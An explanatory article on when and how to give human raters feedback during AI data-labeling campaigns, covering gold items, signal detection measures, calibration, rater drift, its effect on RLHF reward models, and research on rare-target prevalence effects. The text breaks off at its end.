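# When to Tell Raters the Correct Answers During Long Labeling and Evaluation Campaigns

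## What feedback to raters is and what it can change

Developers of AI systems depend on people who label data, compare model outputs and search for failures. These people are all raters, whatever their job title (annotator, marker, judge, labeler), and they can work on one campaign for weeks or months. Feedback to raters is what the organisers tell them during a campaign about the correct answers or their own accuracy.

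Suppose a company wants to know which of 10,000 chatbot answers are harmful. It hires 50 raters for eight weeks and sends each answer to five of them, or 1,000 judgments per rater. Before the work starts, a panel of experts discusses 400 other answers until it agrees on a verdict for each, and finds a quarter of them harmful. The organisers can mix these 400 into the ordinary work. They then have to decide whether to tell raters when they get one wrong.

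### Gold items and feedback schedules

The panel's verdicts are the campaign's **ground truth**, the answers the organisers treat as correct. Ground truth can be a fact, a later outcome (a biopsy that settles what an X-ray showed) or, as here, a consensus of experts, which is the least reliable of the three. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks with one shared truth from tasks where each rater may hold a stable truth of their own. For example, two raters judging whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive can each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other. Showing one of them the panel's verdict tells that rater whose standard the company wants, rather than correcting a mistake, though doing so may be sensible.

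Each of the 400 answers is a **gold item**, an item whose ground truth the organisers already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends gold items whose answers are certain and which match the rest of the work in format and distribution. Meeting both conditions is hard because if the company keeps only the items on which its whole panel agreed at once, the gold items will be easier than the other 10,000 answers, and raters' accuracy on them will overstate their accuracy on the rest.

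**Hidden gold** is a gold item that the organisers score without telling the rater that it was a test or what the answer was. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a collection of emotional speech, placed two such items at random in each set of tasks. **Visible gold** is a gold item whose correct answer the rater sees after answering. Some campaigns mix the two. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) used hidden test questions for at least a fifth of each rater's judgments, and alerted raters only when they failed one.

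The **feedback schedule** is the plan of when answers come out. The company in the example could

- go through gold items with the raters in a training week, before the real work;
- show the correct answer straight after each gold item;
- save the answers up and discuss them in batches, say every second Friday;
- reveal them at the end, too late to affect the labels;
- never reveal them.

It could also combine these, using 100 items for training and keeping 300 hidden. Timing is one of several choices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) takes two more from earlier research: how specific the feedback is (a bare "wrong" or a detailed comment) and who gives it (the organiser, an expert, a fellow rater, or raters reviewing their own work).

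The content of the feedback matters at least as much. **Outcome feedback** gives the correct answer to a single item, such as "You marked this answer harmless, but it is harmful." **Performance feedback** summarises a rater's accuracy, bias or calibration over many items, such as "Of the last 50 harmful answers, you caught 40." Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, add a third type, **environmental feedback**, which is information about the task itself. A rater who learns that dangerous instructions are often placed inside a short story has received environmental feedback. In practice, organisers combine these types. A good comment on a failed gold item gives the correct answer, which is outcome feedback, and then the reason, which is environmental feedback.

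### Four things that can change

Feedback may change a rater's **knowledge of the rules**. For example, if the guidelines never mentioned drug doses, a rater who could always see the doses learns that they count from the first revealed answer about them.

Feedback may also change **discrimination**, the rater's ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. For example, a rater gains discrimination by learning to notice when a harmless-looking chemistry answer contains a working recipe.

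The **criterion** is how much evidence a rater requires before saying "yes", which here means labeling an answer harmful. After three alerts in a row about missed harmful answers, a rater may start flagging anything doubtful without getting better at telling harmful from harmless. The criterion also changes with **prevalence**, the share of items in the category raters are looking for. Raters tend to require more evidence when such items are rare.

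Feedback can also change **effort**. A rater who knows that someone checks the work may read to the end of each answer. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023), a review of research on labeling, cites evidence that dishonest answers became less common when raters sensed that they might be caught. Raters only have to believe that a check exists for this to work, so they don't need to be told the correct answers.

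Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates discrimination from criterion. Each chatbot answer gives the rater some impression of harmfulness. Harmful answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the rater says "harmful" whenever the impression passes a threshold. The organisers can't observe impressions. They can observe two rates on the gold items: the hit rate H (the share of harmful answers that the rater marks harmful) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless answers that the rater marks harmful). From these,

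d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. (In Excel it is the function NORMSINV.) To see why the formulas work, put the average impression from harmless answers at 0, the average from harmful ones at d', and the threshold at k. Then z(H) = d' − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting gives d'. Adding, halving and changing the sign gives k − d'/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, and that distance is c. A positive c means reluctance to say "harmful".

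For example, a rater might have labeled 200 gold items by the end of week four, 50 harmful and 150 harmless. If the rater flagged 40 of the harmful items and 15 of the harmless ones, then H = 0.80 and F = 0.10. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d' = 2.12 and c = 0.22. This rater discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards "harmless".

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that d' is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, which yes/no judgments alone cannot confirm. A rater with no false alarms has an infinite z, so the common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of gold items of that kind. The two numbers also cannot show which of the four causes is responsible. A rater who doesn't know the rule about doses and a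 rater who skims will both miss harmful answers, and their d' may fall by the same amount. To tell them apart, someone has to look at which items they missed.

The right target is not always c = 0. A company that worries more about missed harm than false alarms may want its raters' c to be below zero. Someone has to decide on the intended criterion before feedback can move raters to it.

### Calibration

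Many campaigns ask for confidence as well as a verdict. **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The same rater's 200 gold judgments might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 100% | 120 | 114 | 95% |

In every row the share correct is below the stated confidence, so the rater is overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an overall accuracy of 87.5%. A rater can also be well calibrated without discriminating at all. Stone and Opel retell a hypothetical case of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated but cannot tell boys from girls. Performance feedback is the natural way to show raters a table like the one above. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of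 feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, divide it further into separate reports on calibration and on resolution (the forecasters' word for discrimination).

Examination boards use "calibration" for something else. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes it as a quality-control process that helps hold essay markers to the scoring standard.

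### Drift and strategic adaptation

This process guards against **drift**, a change over time in the standard a rater applies to the same kind of item. In weeks five to eight, the rater who had 40 hits and 15 false alarms meets the other 200 gold items, again 50 harmful and 150 harmless, and flags 32 of the harmful ones and 6 of the harmless ones. H is now 0.64 and F is 0.04, so d' is 2.11, practically unchanged, while c has risen from 0.22 to 0.70. Overall accuracy has also risen, from 87.5% to 88%. An organiser who watches only the percentage correct will see a steady rater, even though missed harmful answers have increased from 10 to 18.

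Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias, or criterion, changes while their sensitivity stays the same. The distinction matters because a remedy for a changed criterion can fail to fix a loss of sensitivity, and vice versa. Testing organisations check for drift by having markers score old work again. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe rescoring responses from one occasion at a later one to see whether marking has become more lenient or more strict.

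**Strategic adaptation** means changing one's answers to score well on the checks instead of judging the items better. Suppose eleven of the first dozen answers revealed to be harmful mention a weapon. A rater who wants to keep the job starts to mark every mention of a weapon as harmful, including a history essay about the longbow. The rater's accuracy on gold rises, but the labels on the other 10,000 answers get worse. This doesn't require cheating in the ordinary sense. *AVeCQ* (2023), a proposal for a crowdsourcing system, describes a version without gold, in which raters may report their guess at the final answer instead of their own judgment because that answer is computed from their responses and affects their pay.

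### Why a shared shift reaches the model

A majority vote can correct for one rater whose standard drifts, but not for a drift that all the raters share. Suppose each of five raters catches 80% of harmful answers and their misses are independent. The majority then catches 94%. If one rater slips to 64%, the majority still catches 92%, but if all five do, it catches only 75%. Real misses are less independent than this, because some answers are hard for everyone, but a shared drift still lowers the majority's catch rate more than one rater's drift does.

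For labels used to train a system, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how such a shift carries through the later stages of training. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, "feedback" means the labels raters give, not what raters are told. Raters pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. If a fraction f of the judgments comes from raters whose chance of preferring one answer has shifted by δ, the pooled preference shifts by f × δ, and collecting more labels of the same sort does not reduce the shift. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that used to split 50–50 splits 53–47, and a reward model that fits the new split exactly changes the score gap by about 0.12. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for straying from its starting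 point. In the ideal case, the shift multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is more than threefold at λ = 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were writing about stress among raters, but their algebra applies to any shared cause, including a misleading set of revealed answers. Their numbers are illustrations, and the size of the effect in real systems is unmeasured. Shared errors may also do less harm in graded comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models that learned from graded preferences held up well under systematic shifts of the scale and lost more accuracy to heavy random noise. A rater who overstates every preference by one grade still prefers the same answer. The result is less reassuring for harmful-or-harmless labels, where a higher criterion changes the label itself.

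The damage is more direct for labels that *test* a system. Suppose the company's raters judge one version of the chatbot in week one and a new version in week eight, and a quarter of the answers from each are harmful. If all the raters drift like the one above, they flag 27.5% of the first version's answers and 19% of the second's. The new version looks much safer only because the raters' judgments have changed.

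Feedback can cause a shared shift in raters' judgments as well as correct one. When all 50 raters see the same revealed answers in the same week, they tend to move together, which is the goal if the answers are right and representative. But Hettiachchi and colleagues note that the particular examples chosen for training and feedback can introduce a bias, and such a bias reaches all the raters at once.

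### Teaching and measuring with the same items

When organisers reveal the answer to a gold item, the rater learns from it, but the item becomes a less reliable measure. A rater who answers it correctly the second time may have better judgment or may just remember the answer. Other raters may learn the answer too, because, as Beck reports, raters trade strategies in online forums. Small pools of gold items lose their usefulness even faster once raters recognise and flag the repeats.

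Withholding all feedback can also waste money. If the organisers see by week two that a rater misreads the rule about doses and say nothing, they pay for six more weeks of labels they know are wrong.

With 400 gold items, the company has few to spare for teaching. A single rater's fall in hit rate from 0.80 to 0.64, measured on 50 harmful items in each half of the campaign, is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could still be luck. If the company uses half its gold items for teaching, only 25 harmful items remain to measure the rater in each half, and the same fall is about 1.3 standard errors. Pooling the 50 raters makes a shared shift easier to detect, but when they all answer the same items, the gain is smaller than it would be from the same number of independent judgments.

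Performance feedback eases the conflict somewhat, because a summary over 50 items doesn't reveal the correct verdict on any single item. But a summary over two items nearly does, and a perfect score on a batch of any size reveals every correct verdict to a rater who knows which items were in it. The drawback of summaries is that a rater who is told "you miss one harmful answer in five" still doesn't know which ones they missed or why.

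## Laboratory training in confidence judgments

Performance feedback can still correct a rater's confidence quickly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general-knowledge questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Their first experiment ran for 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with comprehensive feedback after every session. According to Stone and Opel, each person received a graph of stated confidence against the share correct, an overall score and a measure of overconfidence, then discussed these results with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

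Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. A second experiment, with training shortened to three sessions, showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks even before training.

Ten of the eleven rounds added little. This one-step gain is consistent with people having learned a simple adjustment, such as saying "100%" less often. If they had been getting better at judging each question, the improvement would probably have been more gradual. For a labeling campaign, this suggests giving one thorough round of performance feedback, then measuring again to check that it worked.

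The training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Raters should therefore train on the campaign's own items, and they may not stay well calibrated if the campaign switches from judging harm to judging factual accuracy.

### What calibration is worth

The usual measure of probability judgments is the **Brier score**, the average of (f − d)² across judgments, where f is the stated probability that something is true and d is 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some experiments on AI debates also score their human judges on stated probabilities.

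To split the score into parts, group the judgments by stated probability. Suppose that n_k of the N judgments carry the probability f_k, that a share d_k of those turn out true, and that the share over all N judgments is D. Then

Brier score = D(1 − D) + (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − d_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (d_k − D)²

The first term is the variability of the outcomes. The second is the calibration penalty, the average squared gap between the probability people state and how often the outcome occurs when they state it. The third is resolution, which lowers the score when outcomes occur at different rates for different stated probabilities.

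Take a rater who says "90% sure" on 100 items and is right on 70. The calibration penalty is (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.04. The rater can remove it by saying "70%" every time, without telling the items apart any better. To do better still, the rater has to notice which items are the doubtful ones:

| Stated confidence | Variability | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 items, 70 right | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
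| 70% on all 100 items, 70 right | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 items (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

All three rows have the same 70 correct verdicts. Calibration training helps a campaign that uses confidence, for instance to send doubtful items to an expert or to give surer raters more weight. It does not improve a plain majority vote. Even when a campaign uses confidence, the gain can be small. For the overconfident rater in the earlier table of 200 gold judgments, the calibration penalty is just under 0.005 of a Brier score of about 0.104, so perfect calibration would improve the score by less than 5%.

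Stone and Opel, following earlier work by Yates and colleagues, separate the probability of an event from the probability of being right. A rater's measured resolution can depend on which of these the form asks for. Suppose a well-calibrated rater gives half the chatbot answers a 75% chance of being harmful and the other half a 25% chance. That rater's resolution is 0.0625, but if the form asks for a verdict and then for confidence in it, the rater enters 75% every time and appears to have no resolution. Organisers who want to measure resolution should ask for the probability that the answer is harmful.

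### How long the gain lasts, and on which items

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not tell their trainees the correct answer to any question during training, which let them reuse the questions as tests. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they brought back 16 of the 24 trainees, ten of them three to six months after training and six after a year, to answer 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. The 15 with usable data had an average calibration penalty of 0.0055, against 0.0118 for 12 untrained people. The trained people said "100%" on 9.6% of the questions and were right on 96% of those, while the untrained people said it on 22.4% and were right on 85%.

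The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the training. The experimenters asked the trained group to be as well calibrated as possible and gave the untrained group no such instruction. The test was also about as hard as the training, with two-thirds of the answers correct in both. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wondered whether the trained group had just been lucky that the difficulty matched.

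That worry comes from the hard–easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes too little with difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured this by dividing the difference in mean confidence between easy and hard questions by the difference in accuracy. A person who adjusts fully scores 1. The untrained group averaged 0.37 and the trained group 0.30, so training had not helped.

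This finding applies well to labeling. Suppose a rater gets 88% of the gold items right and has learned to state 88% confidence on average, but gets only 68% of the ordinary items right because they are harder. With a ratio of 0.30, the 20-point drop in accuracy lowers average confidence by only 6 points, to 82%. The rater is then overconfident by 14 points on the ordinary items, although checks on the gold items would still show perfect calibration.

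### Learning about oneself and learning about the task

Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback on probability forecasts of football game outcomes. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the second, third and fourth. Some received simple outcome feedback. Others received a report on calibration, on resolution, or based on a different way of splitting up the Brier score.

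Only the calibration report made much difference, improving calibration and reducing the tendency to state probabilities that were too high. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the reports on resolution, which included no guidance on what to look for, helped barely more.

The gain again came in a single step, but this time between the second and third sessions, after two rounds of feedback instead of one. The smaller rounds may explain the delay. If a forecaster spreads 55 forecasts evenly over five levels of confidence, each level has 11, and an observed success rate has a standard error of 12 percentage points when the true rate is 80%. With 200 judgments, each level has 40 and the standard error is about 6 points. If this guess is right, organisers should give more weight to the number of judgments than to the number of rounds when they schedule feedback.

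Performance feedback also led people to switch from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones (such as 0.7 instead of 0.73), and those who received calibration or resolution reports used fewer different values. This would produce more ties in a campaign that ranks items by the raters' doubt.

Stone and Opel tested performance feedback against environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 undergraduates, none of whom knew much art history, 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. The performance feedback group received personal calibration graphs and two to five minutes of individual advice, which was mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. The environmental feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period and took a short quiz on slides they had already seen. A control group did something unrelated.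 All three groups then judged 100 new slides. Each set of slides was half hard and half easy.

| Before → after | No feedback | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides, share correct | 58% → 60% | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% |
| Hard slides, overconfidence (points) | 19 → 17 | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 |
| Hard slides, resolution | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
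| Easy slides, share correct | 75% → 79% | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% |
| Easy slides, overconfidence (points) | 5 → 2 | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 |
| Easy slides, resolution | 0.112 → 0.135 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The graphs show that overconfidence fell because people who received this feedback rarely answered 0% or 100% any more and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. The lecture improved resolution and accuracy, but it nearly tripled overconfidence on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer presented the features of each period too absolutely, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

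The evidence for some of these effects is weaker than the table suggests. On the easy slides, the control group also improved, and the drop in overconfidence after performance feedback and the gain in resolution after the lecture were not significantly larger than the control group's change, although the rise in overconfidence after the lecture was. In an older exception, Sharp and colleagues (1988) found that performance feedback improved discrimination but did not change calibration. Stone and Opel think this result was an artifact, because people who use more distinct probabilities get a higher discrimination score even if they know no more than before.

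Of the methods in these experiments, the lecture is the most like a session on labeling guidelines. A team leader who spends half an hour explaining which drug doses count as harmful should expect better labels, but also raters who trust those labels too much. Stone and Opel recommend giving both kinds of feedback together, but if a campaign collects only verdicts, the lecture is the one worth giving.

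### Corrections that go too far

Outcome feedback can also raise or lower confidence, according to Stone and Opel's review of earlier experiments. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. Stankov and Crawford (1997) gave outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, and overconfidence rose. Stone and Opel's explanation is that people use single results to judge how well they are doing, and that these judgments can be wrong.

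That explanation implies that raters who see that they got a series of easy gold items right will conclude that they are good at the whole job. If the organisers show only the gold items that raters tend to fail, raters will conclude that they are bad at it.

General warnings about overconfidence can also make people underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up tested eight people who knew the research on calibration, including the two authors. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average, and their calibration penalty of 0.0100 was not significantly different from that of untrained people. But they adjusted to difficulty better than anyone else, with a ratio of 0.60.

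Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a similar problem in a commercial course. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took three to four hours of online training with six practice tests. After each test, they saw the correct answers and a summary of their performance. Before and after the course, they judged 20 true/false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that were supposed to contain a city's population nine times out of ten.

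The analysts started out overconfident on the ranges, and their calibration there improved by about one standard deviation. They started out underconfident on the true/false statements, and the course made this worse by about 0.37 standard deviations. Overconfidence averaged over both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but the final average is close to zero because opposite errors on the two tasks cancel out. The published averages imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by about 14 points or more on the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 on the statements.

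Improvement on one task was also unrelated to improvement on the other (a correlation of −0.06). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence generally and did not make them better at sensing when they were likely to be wrong. They note that the course materials cover overconfidence far more than underconfidence. The study had no control group, and half the analysts took the second test within a day or so of finishing the course, so it can't show whether even the lower confidence lasted.

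True/false statements are much closer to labeling than ranges are, so this result is a warning against buying a generic course for raters. It would be safer to measure each rater's bias on the campaign's items first, then advise only those who need it, telling them whether to raise or lower their confidence. Short training may be enough for them. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks, and under 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory, but 11 weeks is at least the length of a real campaign.

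Organisers can also try to reduce overconfidence without gold answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen and disregard other evidence, so they asked participants to list reasons for and against each option before choosing. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rate this approach, like their own training, as moderately successful. Listing reasons would be slow for 1,000 chatbot answers, and thinking of reasons they are wrong could make underconfident raters even less confident.

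### Why a careful rater can be badly calibrated

Benson and Önkal's forecasters benefited little from seeing the outcomes. In theory, outcomes should matter a great deal. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, asked when a coherent person expects to be well calibrated. A coherent person is one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them correctly.

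*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) concludes that a coherent forecaster who learns every outcome before making the next judgment always expects to be well calibrated. Roughly, this is because each stated probability already takes account of everything that has happened so far, so the expected gap between outcome and probability is zero. Past errors give no reason to expect the next one to go the same way, and over many judgments the gaps average out.

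Without outcome feedback, a person who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent.

For example, suppose a rater has 100 answers that mention drug doses. The guidelines are unclear, and the rater thinks there is a 70% chance that the expert panel counts such answers as harmful. Saying "70%" each time is coherent, but the panel will have treated all 100 alike, so the share of harmful answers will be either 100% or 0%. The calibration penalty will be 0.09 or 0.49, and the rater can calculate beforehand that its expected value is 0.21. If the rater saw the panel's label for one answer, they would know the labels for the other 99.

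Gaps in knowledge are less related in trivia questions, since not knowing the population of Helsinki has little to do with not knowing the date of Magna Carta. In labeling, raters apply the same guidelines to every item, so one doubt about a rule can affect hundreds of judgments. A bad calibration report may therefore reflect an unclear rule, in which case the right response would be to clarify the rule or reveal one well-chosen gold item rather than tell the rater to be less confident.

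Doubting one's own calibration has the same effect. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people with this doubt will never regard any two events as independent. If I suspect that I am generally overconfident, learning that I was wrong about one item should make me less confident about the next.

Kadane and Lichtenstein speculated that the earlier findings of widespread overconfidence were still valid, but they also concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That conclusion is striking from Lichtenstein, who had published *Training for calibration* two years earlier. However, the theorem describes what an ideal reasoner expects, and real people may not tally their results and correct themselves. Benson and Önkal's participants mostly didn't, which is a reason for organisers to keep the tally for them. But Kelly and Mandel cite an experiment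 by Du and colleagues (2012) in which adding performance feedback to outcome feedback brought no further improvement.

### Immediate, delayed and constant feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their trainees feedback only after 200 questions, and the other experiments on confidence also gave it in batches. The experiments varied the kind or amount of feedback but not the delay, so evidence on timing has to come from studies of other kinds of learning.

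*Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988), a meta-analysis, found that immediate feedback usually worked better than delayed feedback in studies using real classroom quizzes and course material. Delayed feedback usually worked better in laboratory experiments where people had to learn the content of the test itself. Labeling is more like the classroom, because raters need to apply a rule to new items, and learning the content of the test would only mean memorising the gold answers.

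Delaying feedback also lets errors accumulate. If raters in the eight-week campaign got feedback every second Friday, a rater who misread a rule could get up to 250 of their 1,000 judgments wrong before finding out.

A drawback of constant feedback is that people may come to rely on it. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out this **guidance hypothesis** in a 1984 review of research on learning movements. They argued that frequent feedback steers people to the right response during practice but leaves them doing worse once it stops. Schmidt and colleagues (1989) tested this with a task that required precisely timed movements. Some people saw their result after every attempt, and others saw a summary after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. People whose summaries covered more attempts did worse during practice but better on a later test without feedback.

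It's unclear how far this applies to raters. Someone practising a movement repeats it and can correct the last error directly, whereas each chatbot answer is new. The hypothesis also doesn't hold for all movements. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) found that frequent feedback helped people learn a more complex skill on a ski simulator. The method of testing does carry over. Accuracy while raters are seeing the correct answers is weak evidence of what they have learned, so organisers should measure it again on hidden gold after the feedback stops. They should also measure the criterion, which feedback can shift too.

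Feedback of any kind can lower performance. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average performer ahead of about 66% of people who received no feedback. But more than a third of the effects were negative. Sampling error could not account for this, and neither could the difference between praise and criticism. In a later short paper, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that information about success and information about failure have different effects on average.

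Their theory is that feedback helps less the more it shifts attention from the task to the self. If so, a comment such as "doses above the medical limit count as harmful" should help more than "you rank 41st out of 50 raters". The meta-analysis covers many kinds of tasks, most of them unlike labeling, so neither the average nor the one-third figure should be used to predict the results of a particular campaign.

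A company with 50 raters could run its own test by giving feedback to a random half for two weeks and comparing the two halves' scores on hidden gold items. With 25 raters in each half, an effect of 0.41 standard deviations would be only about one and a half standard errors, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Comparing each rater's score with their score from before the test would help, if there are enough hidden items to measure individual raters well.

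## Rare targets in medical images

Some raters spend weeks looking for things that rarely appear. In breast screening, perhaps one image in 200 shows a cancer. Psychologists call the thing a rater is looking for a **target**, and they have found that when targets become rare, people can become either more or less likely to identify something as a target.

In the older finding, called the **low-prevalence effect**, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, the share of weapons people missed rose considerably, mainly because they required stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion).

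Levari and colleagues (2018) found the opposite. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, and as blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. In this effect, called **prevalence-induced concept change**, a category widens as its clear members become rarer.

If harmful chatbot answers became rarer from month to month during a labeling campaign, the first effect would make raters overlook the few that remained. The second would make them flag answers they used to accept, so the chatbot's improvement would look smaller than it was.

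### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Whether people learn the correct answers explains much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 60 people judge coloured dots online and analysed the results of 51. Each person did two runs of 600 dots, one with feedback after every dot and one with none. In both runs, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the colour scale. The share then dropped to 10% without warning.

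After the drop, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it, so their criterion rose with feedback and fell without it. Their d' stayed largely unchanged in both cases. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, and the result with feedback was the same. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not yet done the feedback run, while the others kept the strict standard they had just learned.

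Feedback also led people to draw the line between blue and purple in much the same place, whereas people without it drew the line in different places. An organiser who tracks agreement between raters would count this as progress, even while the raters were missing more targets. Once blue was rare, people with feedback also missed some of the bluest dots, so the extra misses were not all borderline cases.

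Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor how often they say "yes" and, if they get feedback, what kind of errors they make. The table shows both for a rater whose d' stays at 1.5 and whose criterion stays at 0.

| Per 100 items | 50% targets | 10% targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 50 | 28 |
| Misses | 11 | 2 |
| False alarms | 11 | 20 |

Without feedback, this rater notices only that they are saying "yes" much less often than before. Targets may have become rare, or the rater may have become too strict. A rater who suspects they are being too strict will start saying "yes" to more doubtful items. With feedback, the rater sees about nine false alarms for every miss and tries to reduce the false alarms by saying "yes" less often.

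This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not measure what people were monitoring. It fits with evidence that people who know targets are rare become stricter about reporting them, even without feedback. Trueblood and colleagues, for example, told people the prevalence at the start of each block of images and gave no feedback, and the low-prevalence effect still appeared. An organiser who mentions in the instructions that only 2% of answers are harmful may therefore make raters stricter than intended about calling an answer harmful.

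Feedback seems to matter in visual search too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, with no consistent effect on their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d'). The rise was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every item than in studies with none.

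That last figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. It also comes from comparing different studies rather than from a single experiment that randomly assigned people to feedback. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

The meta-analysis's one result on timing is that feedback given as a summary after each block had no reliable effect on the criterion. All six estimates come from a single publication, so this is only a weak reason to prefer summaries to item-by-item answers when targets are rare.

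### What raters carry into the next block

Organisers often give feedback in a training week and then stop. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested what happens after feedback stops, using an app where people compete for cash prizes by labeling medical images. Over six days, 803 people made 311,842 decisions about whether a photograph showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. In each block of 80 images, either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and people worked with or without being told whether each answer was right.

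Within a block, people given feedback were stricter when melanomas were rare, as is usual. Without feedback, the criterion hardly differed, at 0.34 when half the images were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were.

The new result came from 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people were stricter in the next block, whatever its type, and after one with feedback and many melanomas, they were more lenient. The shifts were 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one.

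This carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not measurably weaken as the time between blocks increased. Wolfe compares it to learning a fact. However, less than a day passed between blocks in 84% of the pairs, so the evidence is stronger for gaps of hours than for gaps of days. People also chose how many blocks to do, so some contributed many more pairs than others. The pattern held when Wolfe used only each person's first two blocks, but some of the effects were no longer statistically reliable.

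In a campaign, then, the mix of labels in visible gold can set the raters' standard for the work that follows. Wolfe points out that some mix between 20% and 50% may leave the average criterion unchanged, but nobody has found it, and it probably differs between tasks.

Expertise offers some protection. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed 25 novices and 21 professionals (mostly medical technologists) pictures of white blood cells. They asked whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Each person did two runs of 360 cells, one with feedback and one without. Blasts made up half of the first 120 cells in each run and a fifth of the remaining 240.

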